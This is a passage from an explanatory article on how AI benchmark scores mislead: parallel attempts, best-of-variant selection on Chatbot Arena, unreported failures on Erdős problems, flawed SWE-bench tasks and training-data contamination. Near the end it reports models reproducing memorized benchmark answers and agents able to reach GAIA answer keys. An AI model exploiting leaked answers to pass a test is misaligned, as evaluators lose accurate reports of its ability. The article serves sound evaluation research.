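Success within several attempts is also the right measure for some questions about danger. People who assess whether a model could help an attacker want to know what the model can do at its best, since attackers may try repeatedly and can usually see whether a break-in worked. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, where a model must figure out how a program works without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7%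 within four.

If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance of solving each task, four attempts would have solved 96% of them. They solved only 68.7%, so its failures must have been concentrated on tasks that it could rarely or never do. Three more attempts removed over nine tenths of Astra's failures, so it had few such tasks left. An attacker willing to retry would have gained much more from the newer model than the single-attempt scores suggest. A company that wanted to have Astra do this work unsupervised would still start from its single-attempt score of 88.0%, unless it could recognize which attempt had succeeded.

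### Parallel attempts in launch tables

Developers usually release a model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of its rivals. In 2025, some of these tables included scores from several attempts with a selection step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified in the ordinary way and 79.4% with what the company called high compute. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%. For the higher scores, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded repairs that broke the project's visible tests and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. Anthropic used no information from the hidden tests.

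These were fair scores for the procedure and very different from pass@k, although the two can look alike. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), a guide from a company with its own coding agent, gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark as 77.2%, or 82.0% with parallel attempts. In Verdent's agent, the same model solved 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Anthropic's 82.0% is the share of problems on which the selected repair worked, while Verdent's 81.2% is the share on which at least one of three repairs worked, and a user would still have to find out which one.

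Customers who bought Claude 4 did not get the procedure behind the higher scores. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation arguably misleading because the scores came from a version that users could not access. Developers could copy part of the procedure by paying for several attempts and running their own tests on each, but the scoring model was internal. They also could not work out what the extra seven points would cost, because Anthropic did not give the number of attempts. Sonnet 4 cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4 ($3 against $15 per million input tokens, and $15 against $75 per million output tokens), so five attempts with Sonnet would cost about as much as one with Opus if each attempt used the same number of tokens.

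The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab spent about $2,300 to run CodeMonkeys on all of SWE-bench Verified, or $4.60 per problem for generating ten candidate repairs and selecting one. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with a cheap model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But they used the benchmark's tests to identify the successes, so only someone who already had those tests could get the same saving.

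Other developers have sold products with the retries built in. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think generates several possible solutions in parallel, compares them and picks one, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 3 Deep Think arriva su Google AI Ultra*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported in February 2026 that an upgraded version scored 84.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 31.1%. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, the two were half a point apart. It is unclear how much of the difference on the puzzles came from parallel attempts and how much from longer reasoning. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use Deep Think in the Gemini app, and developers could apply for early access, so customers were buying the mode that produced the scores.

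A premium mode can cost many times more yet score only slightly higher on some tests. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 12 times the per-token price of GPT-5.2. Pro scored 12.1 points higher on BrowseComp, a test of web research, but only 1.3 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.8 points higher on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Parallel attempts are less prominent in the newest tables. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra shows the 88.0% from SRE-Bench, and the 99.2% appears only in the text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the model it released in November 2026, has no separate row or column for parallel attempts. Both companies instead report results at high effort settings, which control how much work a model puts into a task. OpenAI gives the best score at any setting, and Anthropic generally gives the score at the highest one. A customer who uses a lower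 setting to save money may get worse results. OpenAI also says that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly.

Some retrying now happens inside the agent. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as testing its own work as it goes and directing hundreds of subordinate agents on long jobs, so a single attempt may include many rejected drafts. Counting all this as one attempt is fair, since customers get the same behavior and pay for the tokens, at $8 per million for input and $40 per million for output. But two single-attempt scores can involve very different amounts of work.

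Cost per task is therefore useful to know alongside the score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. At that ratio, a buyer could run Astra 20 times for the price of one Fable attempt, but the extra attempts would help only if the buyer could tell which was best. For another test, on spreadsheets and financial reports, OpenAI published a figure that gives no credit for retries. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

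## What happens when only the best results are reported?

A developer may test several versions of a system, or run the same version several times, and publish only the highest score. That score will usually be too high, even if every test was fair.

Suppose a company builds ten variants of an agent, each with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and tests them all on the same 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points, so a score of 77% or 83% would be unremarkable. The average of the ten scores is a fair estimate of the true rate. But the chance that none of the ten scores above 80% is well under 1%, so the highest score almost always overstates that variant's true rate.

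The size of the error depends on how many scores the company can choose from. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of two is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value, the highest of ten is 1.54 above, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 above. With ten variants and a standard error of 2.83 points, the average excess is 1.54 × 2.83, or about 4.4 points, so the company would typically announce about 84%. The table gives the average excess, in points, for variants with a true rate of 80%.

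| Variants tested | 200 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent. Variants of one model often fail on the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together and differ less. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the excess for ten variants and 200 questions would fall from 4.4 points to 3.1. If ten all-or-nothing agents solved exactly the same questions, they would all get the same score, and choosing the best would add no excess.

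Choosing the variant with the best test score gives the user nothing extra if the variants are equally good, unlike best-of-n within a task, where the user receives the chosen answer. In practice the variants will differ somewhat. Suppose their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points around 80%. Their variance is then 4 and the variance due to luck is 8, so a third of the variance in scores comes from real differences. The best of ten will score about 5.3 points above the average, and on average a third of that lead, or 1.8 points, is real. The company is right to release that variant, but it should expect about 82% from it rather than 85%. Testing the winner again on fresh questions would give an unbiased score.

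### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, researchers and the operators of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, disagreed about how much this kind of selection mattered there. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts these votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

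In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies privately tested many variants under anonymous names, and that the leaderboard showed a score only for a version the company chose to release. To identify who owned the variants, they collected about 5,800 battles and recorded the models' answers to questions about their identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google. Another 16 on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The conference version of the paper adds that the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

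Eight of the 13 authors work for Cohere, which develops competing models. They disclose this and say the study grew out of Cohere's experience submitting models to the leaderboard.

The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's unreleased variants, so they ran a test with Cohere's models. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates by Cohere's internal measures. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

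The scores of the two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Keeping the higher of two such scores would raise the reported score by about 6 points on average, and keeping the highest of 27 would raise it by a little over 20. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by chance alone. Voters probably did prefer one version to the other, though two submissions are too few to measure by how much.

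Singh and colleagues also simulated a provider that chose the best of up to 50 variants with an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. These figures conflict, because a 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between scores, which would make the gain from ten variants only about 41 points. In a second simulation, a provider whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could pick the best of several variants, while the rival submitted only one.

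### The organizers' reply and the current rules

The organization behind the leaderboard, which now calls itself Arena, replied that the large gains came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that this estimate came from simulating identical submissions using real voting data, so it measures luck alone. The gain from luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so with 1,000 votes per variant, Arena's current minimum for a stable rating, the same calculation would give about 19 points.

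Arena also correctly pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were not evidence of a real difference. For the same reason, publishing only the higher score would mislead people.

The two sides disagree more about variants that really are unequal. Arena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the bias from luck disappears as new users vote on the released version. The 1.8-point real lead in the earlier example would and should survive any number of fresh votes. But the leaderboard measures only what its visitors like. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well. If a company chose the variant with the most appealing format from 27 candidates, fresh votes would confirm that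 people preferred it but wouldn't show whether it was better at anything else.

Singh and colleagues believed that only some providers knew they could test several variants. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Arena has a commercial interest too, since it supports itself by selling evaluations to customers including model developers, according to its *FAQ*.

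The researchers recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and limit private variants, perhaps to three per provider at a time. They also asked it to remove proprietary and open models in equal proportions, to schedule battles where scores were most uncertain, and to list every model it removed.

Arena now keeps a public list of models that it has retired from battles, but it has not adopted the first two recommendations. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy dated April 30, let providers test multiple variants before release and receive the results privately. Its successor, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules. If a provider then releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025, Arena had proposed this label only when more than ten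 models were tested in parallel, and it would have required 2,000 new votes. The label now applies to every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but Arena does not specify how many votes are needed.

Neither policy requires a provider to reveal how many variants it tried. Willison had asked for a footnote beside the top model giving that number and the scores of the unreleased variants. Readers could then judge whether the company had found one lucky or unusually crowd-pleasing version or had built a family of models that all scored well.

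### Reporting one lucky run

A team can also benefit from luck by running the same system more than once. Bjarnason and colleagues ran an agent built on Qwen3-32B, one of their three open models, ten times. Its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% and averaged 23.9%. A team that published only the best run would have reported a score 2.5 points above the agent's average.

Across all twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, the highest of ten runs should be about 2.3 points above the average. Scores vary less between runs than they would if all tasks were equally difficult, because some tasks always pass or always fail. For a score of 24% on 500 equally difficult tasks, the standard error would be 1.9 points, but Qwen3-32B's runs had a standard deviation of 1.4.

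Researchers often compare a single run of a new agent with a single run of an old one. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1. If the agents are equally good, the new one will score at least 2 points higher about 17% of the time, and at least 3 points higher about 8% of the time. So a reported rise from 31% to 33%, an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, is weak evidence of an improvement.

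The evidence is even weaker if the team tried several changes and reported only the one that worked. Suppose it tries ten changes that make no difference, runs each once and compares them all with one run of the original agent. It then has a better than even chance of seeing at least one gain of 2 points or more. Each result may be honestly obtained, but a reader who sees only the best one can't tell that the team tried nine other changes.

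Gains of two or three points can be real. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in a power analysis that about four runs of each agent are enough to detect a 3-point gain. Very high scores also vary less between runs. On 500 tasks, an agent that averages 95% has a standard deviation between runs of at most about 1 point if its attempts are independent.

### Solved problems without the failures

In mathematics, the unreported results are usually failures. Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a user, Neel Somani, had solved one with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The article also included a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao.

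Tao (2026) wrote that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and make no progress have little incentive to report it, and that the failures they do report are less likely to spread on social media. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for building a database that records both successes and failures. Its data suggested a true success rate of only one or two percent on the Erdős problems, with most successes on the easier ones. With more than 600 problems open, Tao thought even that rate amounted to an impressive number of contributions.

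In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Erdős's about points in the plane. The disproof would be valid even if the system had failed at every other problem it tried. But people use benchmark scores to predict what a system will do next, and for that they need to know about its failures as well. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls announcements that report only successes "a numerator without a denominator". Five announced solutions could have come from five attempts or from five thousand.

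Google DeepMind researchers published the total number of problems their AI attempted in one project. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent called Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and passed 212 of them to people as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, narrowed these to 27 candidates for experts to examine closely.

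| Outcome | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially correct, according to the agent's verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Definitely graded by people | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid answers to the wrong question, often one that a loose definition or a mistake in the problem's wording had made trivial. Nine of the remaining 13 answered problems that had already been solved in the literature. The agent had found five of those solutions there and apparently rediscovered the other four. The last four answers were new, but the mathematicians did not think any of them was enough for a research paper by itself.

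One could therefore report a success rate of 31.5%, 6.5%, 1.9% or 0.6% for the same project, depending on whether answers must be meaningful or just technically correct, whether old results count, and whether the rate is based on graded answers or all 700 problems attempted. The rates based on all 700 problems may be slightly low because people did not grade the answers that the agent's verifier had rejected.

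Feng and colleagues say that, on Tao's advice, they emphasized the figures for wrong answers. They observe that people who argue AI is accelerating science usually point to cases where it was faster than a person and leave out the time experts spent checking bad answers. In their own project, the slowest step was finding out whether a correct answer was new and whether it addressed the intended question. They once counted nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts searched the literature. If they had announced each solution as soon as someone confirmed the mathematics, they would have had to retract more than half of those claims.

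### Choosing what to show

A company also chooses which benchmarks appear in its announcement. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. On the five benchmarks most favorable to one model, that model will lead by an average of about 3.4 points. Its developer could publish only those five results, with every score unaltered. Choosing certain benchmarks may be reasonable, for example if a company that sells a coding agent reports coding tests, but the company should then be able to explain the choice before seeing the scores.

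A team that tries ten prompts on a test and reports only the best score is selecting in the same way as the company with ten variants, although a better prompt can be a real improvement if customers get it too. A recorded demonstration usually shows one success and no score. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and the recording of that success may look just like one from an agent that never fails.

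In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Arena's leaderboard, but the ranked version was an experimental model that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. The votes therefore didn't measure the public version that people could download. Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was a customized one. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and said that it was adding the public version to its leaderboard. Under its current rules, a provider that wants a leaderboard score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

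### Setting the rules before the test

Researchers in other sciences usually address this by registering a test in advance. Before seeing any results, they write down which systems they will test, on which tasks, how many times and what will count as success. They then publish every result the plan covers.

*FrontierMath Erdős* applies much of this to open mathematics problems. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 conjectures and gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A model had to submit a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean would accept. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

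The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and reported these separately. Altogether, Astra resolved five conjectures. It succeeded on one in all six attempts, on another in all four, on a third in two of four, and on each of the last two in one of three. All 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures failed. The headline "AI solves five Erdős problems" would have been true, but readers would not have learned from it how reliably Astra solves such problems or how much the attempts cost. The 68 attempts in the main test cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per success, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved.

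The budget limit also affected which results counted toward the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers' software used an older model's rates and let Astra spend almost twice as much as they intended. During the main test, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1931, at a true cost of $405. Because that exceeded the $300 limit, Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the benchmark score and reported it among the additional results. The disproof is valid, but counting it would have raised Astra's score from two to three by giving it more money than the rules allowed. The researchers acknowledge that the correction was imperfect because Astra had paced its work according to the wrong budget.

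Registration has a loophole when the questions are public, because a developer can run the test privately as often as it likes and register the official run once it knows what to expect. An outside evaluator can prevent much of this if it uses new questions, runs every system itself and publishes all the results.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep unreleased models private, as Singh and colleagues accept. Developers can still use separate questions to choose a model and to score it. The company with ten variants could use 100 of its 200 questions to choose a variant and the other 100 to measure it. The published score would have a standard error of 4 points instead of 2.8, but it would no longer be too high on average.

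## How does the choice of test tasks change a score?

The choice of tasks can distort a score even if a developer registers the test in advance and publishes every result. Real work includes many jobs that make poor test questions, and benchmark builders usually leave them out. The remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the real work, so the score can be too high or too low.

### From real problems to a test set

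Suppose an airline turns a year of customer service chats into a benchmark. It drops requests that reviewers interpret differently, such as "sort out my booking". It also drops requests that depend on something outside the chat, such as a promise a colleague made by phone, because the test environment contains only the database and the written policy.

Other chats are left out because a program can't grade their outcomes. It can check that a refund reached the right card, but not whether the agent calmed an angry passenger. The test also leaves out most uncooperative customers. A language model playing the customer, as in τ-bench, usually answers the agent's questions and stays until the end, while a real customer may ignore a question or leave halfway through. Finally, the airline drops requests that its own staff never resolved, because it can't be sure a solution exists.

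Software benchmarks go through similar steps. SWE-bench, from which OpenAI later drew SWE-bench Verified, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem includes a bug report, the fix that the project's maintainers accepted, and tests for that fix, so the collection excludes bugs that nobody managed to fix.

A researcher at METR acknowledged similar limits in January 2026. The tasks behind METR's time horizons are mostly well defined and need little background knowledge, and none involves interacting with a person. Developers also train their models heavily on work that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real performance, a benchmark would need gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones used in training, and the researcher considers these hard to create. METR also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking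 at a computer screen than for software tasks.

### Putting the missing cases back

If the airline knows how its agent does on the cases it removed, it can correct the score with a weighted average. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of clean requests and 60% of the rest, and 30% of real requests belong to the second group. Its overall success rate is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 84.5%

Based on the benchmark, we would expect the agent to fail on one request in 20, but it actually fails on about three in 20. Most of the failures come from the messy requests, so even if the agent handled every clean request correctly, its overall success rate would only reach 88%.

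The benchmark score is only one of the three numbers in this calculation. An airline that knew the score and the share of messy requests, but not how the agent handled them, would know only that the overall rate was between 66.5% and 96.5%. It could narrow this range by having people grade the agent's work on 200 messy requests, which would estimate the 60% rate with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Since messy requests are 30% of the total, this would add only about 1 point of uncertainty to the overall rate.

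The correction works only if the tasks in each group resemble the real requests in that group, which is the problem of generalized accuracy again. It also can't account for a kind of request that nobody thought to collect.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers call a closely related problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test may work better on patients with obvious symptoms than on doubtful cases, so a study that recruits mostly obvious cases can make the test seem better than it is.

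Lachs and colleagues (1992) measured how the choice of patients changes a diagnostic test's score in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*. They studied 366 adults whose doctors had ordered a urine test for a suspected infection. Before testing, the doctors estimated each patient's chance of having one. A dipstick test then detected 92% of the infections among the 107 patients whose doctors had put the chance above half, but only 56% among the other 259. A clinic that had tried the dipstick only on the first group would have expected it to miss about 8% of infections, but it missed 44% among the doubtful patients, who most needed a test.

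The dipstick did better with the doubtful patients when they were uninfected, giving a correct negative result to 78% of them, compared with 42% in the group with more obvious symptoms. So clear-cut cases don't always make a test look better. Similarly, removing tasks from an AI benchmark may not raise scores, because builders often remove tasks for being hard to grade, and such tasks are not necessarily hard to do.

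### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, then runs hidden tests on the changed code. By 2024, OpenAI had found that many of the problems were unfair. Some tests rejected correct repairs, some bug reports had several reasonable interpretations, and some tests failed because of details such as the Python version. These flaws could all make models look less capable than they were.

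OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three independently reviewing each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed, reasoning that maintainers had accepted the original fixes and three people had checked each problem.

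By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

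In 49 of these problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem's bug report. A model that solved the problem but gave the function any other name would fail.

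In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the report had not requested. One report described a mathematical function that missed a solution in a special case. The maintainers had fixed that bug together with two others, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the bug they had been told about but still failed the tests. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

The 59.4% is the error rate among problems that were difficult for o3, not across the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems already make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate. The true share may be higher, because the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong repairs. A model may pass such tests every time, and OpenAI did not review the problems that o3 always passed.

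If the 82 flawed problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 95%. That is an average of 25 failures in 500 problems, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 on average. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but it may also have seen the answers before.

### Answers from memory

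Researchers call a test contaminated when a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to contamination because its bug reports and fixes are on the public web, where AI developers collect training data.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

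OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for memorized details of each problem, over up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the repair, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact repair from a fragment of the description. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting these scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

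These examples show that the models had memorized some problems, but not how much that raised their scores. Anthropic tried to find out for Claude Mythos Preview. *SWE-bench*, a summary of the company's analysis, explains that another Claude model estimated the probability that each repair came from memory, looking for signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any model in the comparison. Mythos Preview still scored higher than earlier models, however strict the probability cutoff was. Memory therefore probably does not explain most of the improvement, although a model might benefit from having seen a repair without copying it recognizably.

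Another check is to test a model on questions written after its training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on a version OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory of the older flaws may not explain the whole drop, since the recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

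### SWE-bench Pro and its replacements

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and the repairs often involve several files. When Scale Labs, which created SWE-bench Pro, first tested leading models on it, GPT-5 scored highest at 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 23.1%. Most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Both benchmarks consist of real programming work, so a buyer who saw only one would have a very different impression of the same models than a buyer who saw only the other.

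Within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned against the switch. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen problems with help from Claude. The tests often barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register on a website without an email address, but every test supplied one. In another task, the original programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied their tests, so a model that wrote the feature correctly would fail.

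Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, also examined Pro's graders. It found wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

OpenAI then did its own audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and teams of five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracts the recommendation. Many tests were too strict, as before, but others were too lenient. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

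By then the best score on Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes could be incomplete repairs that passed lenient tests, or correct repairs that happened to match a strict test.

*SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a blog post by the software company Hyrax, dates the audit to July 8 and argues that it undermines every purchase that relied on Pro scores that year. This claim is too strong for comparisons between models, because a task that every model fails lowers all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The lower scores do matter to someone who wants to know how often a model's repairs will work.

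Developers have since moved to other tests, including Datacurve's DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its design avoids some of the earlier problems. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have trained on them. People also wrote each grader by hand to check what the program does, however the model wrote it. Datacurve still had to revise the benchmark by mid-June 2026. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) explains that Datacurve removed tests that gave inconsistent results and began grading the agent's code in a clean, separate environment. Scores changed little after the revision.

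The table shows some of the coding results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Terminal-Bench, an agent does tasks through a computer's command line.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 47.5% |

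The four models score almost the same on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench, Astra solves three times as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company choosing between these two models would need to know which benchmark was closer to its own work, and should not give much weight to the small differences on DeepSWE. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran DeepSWE, Sol scored 72% and Astra 68%, whereas OpenAI reported a higher score for Astra than for Sol.

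Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents combines DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a third test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it used two other tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on one and 69.9% on the other.

### When curation lowers a score

Benchmark builders have little use for tasks that every model solves, because such tasks can't show which model is better. The METR researcher says METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in one or two years. A model's score on such tasks can be far below its success rate on ordinary work.

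Benchmark builders also replace a test when models start to do well on it. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Anthropic, and 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to OpenAI. The two companies' testing conditions may have differed, but a gap of nearly 40 points is hard to explain without harder tasks. Anyone who saw only the newer score might think the model was much less capable.

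Errors in test tasks can also lower scores. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser's team used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, and found that agents were significantly more accurate on these than on the full set.

The agents' confidence also matched their results better on the 26 tasks. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But removing the faulty tasks did not reliably make agents look more consistent, because an agent that fails the same broken task all five times counts as perfectly consistent on it.

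*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) removed τ-bench's faulty airline tasks in two steps. The table shows its results for a simple GPT-4o agent that attempted each task five times.

| Tasks included | Single-attempt success rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks | 39.6% | 18.0% |
| Without wrong answer keys | 49.4% | 26.5% |
| Also without faulty customer instructions | 52.3% | 29.0% |

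The same nine tasks, which the agent passed on all five attempts, account for all three pass^5 figures. The score rises by more than half because the researchers removed other tasks, reducing the total from 50 to 34 and then to 31. The agent passed 18 of 95 attempts on the 19 removed tasks.

The higher figure is still the better estimate, at least after the first step, because an agent should not lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong answer. The second step is more debatable. Faulty instructions to a simulated customer make a bad test, but real customers can be confusing too, and an airline would want to know how the agent handles them.

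New benchmarks still have faulty graders. *Veritas* (2026) examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. This could happen when the policy forbids what the customer wants. The grader gives an agent that does nothing the same result as one that solves the task correctly, so it can overstate the agent's performance. In the same study, the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 failed the benchmark's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. The researchers treated these failures as problems in setting up the test environment, but an agent running in the same environment might have failed even with a correct solution.

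### Leaked answers in GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton used it alongside τ-bench. They report in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* that in 2026 they audited the software that ran their agent and found three ways the agent could access the answers.

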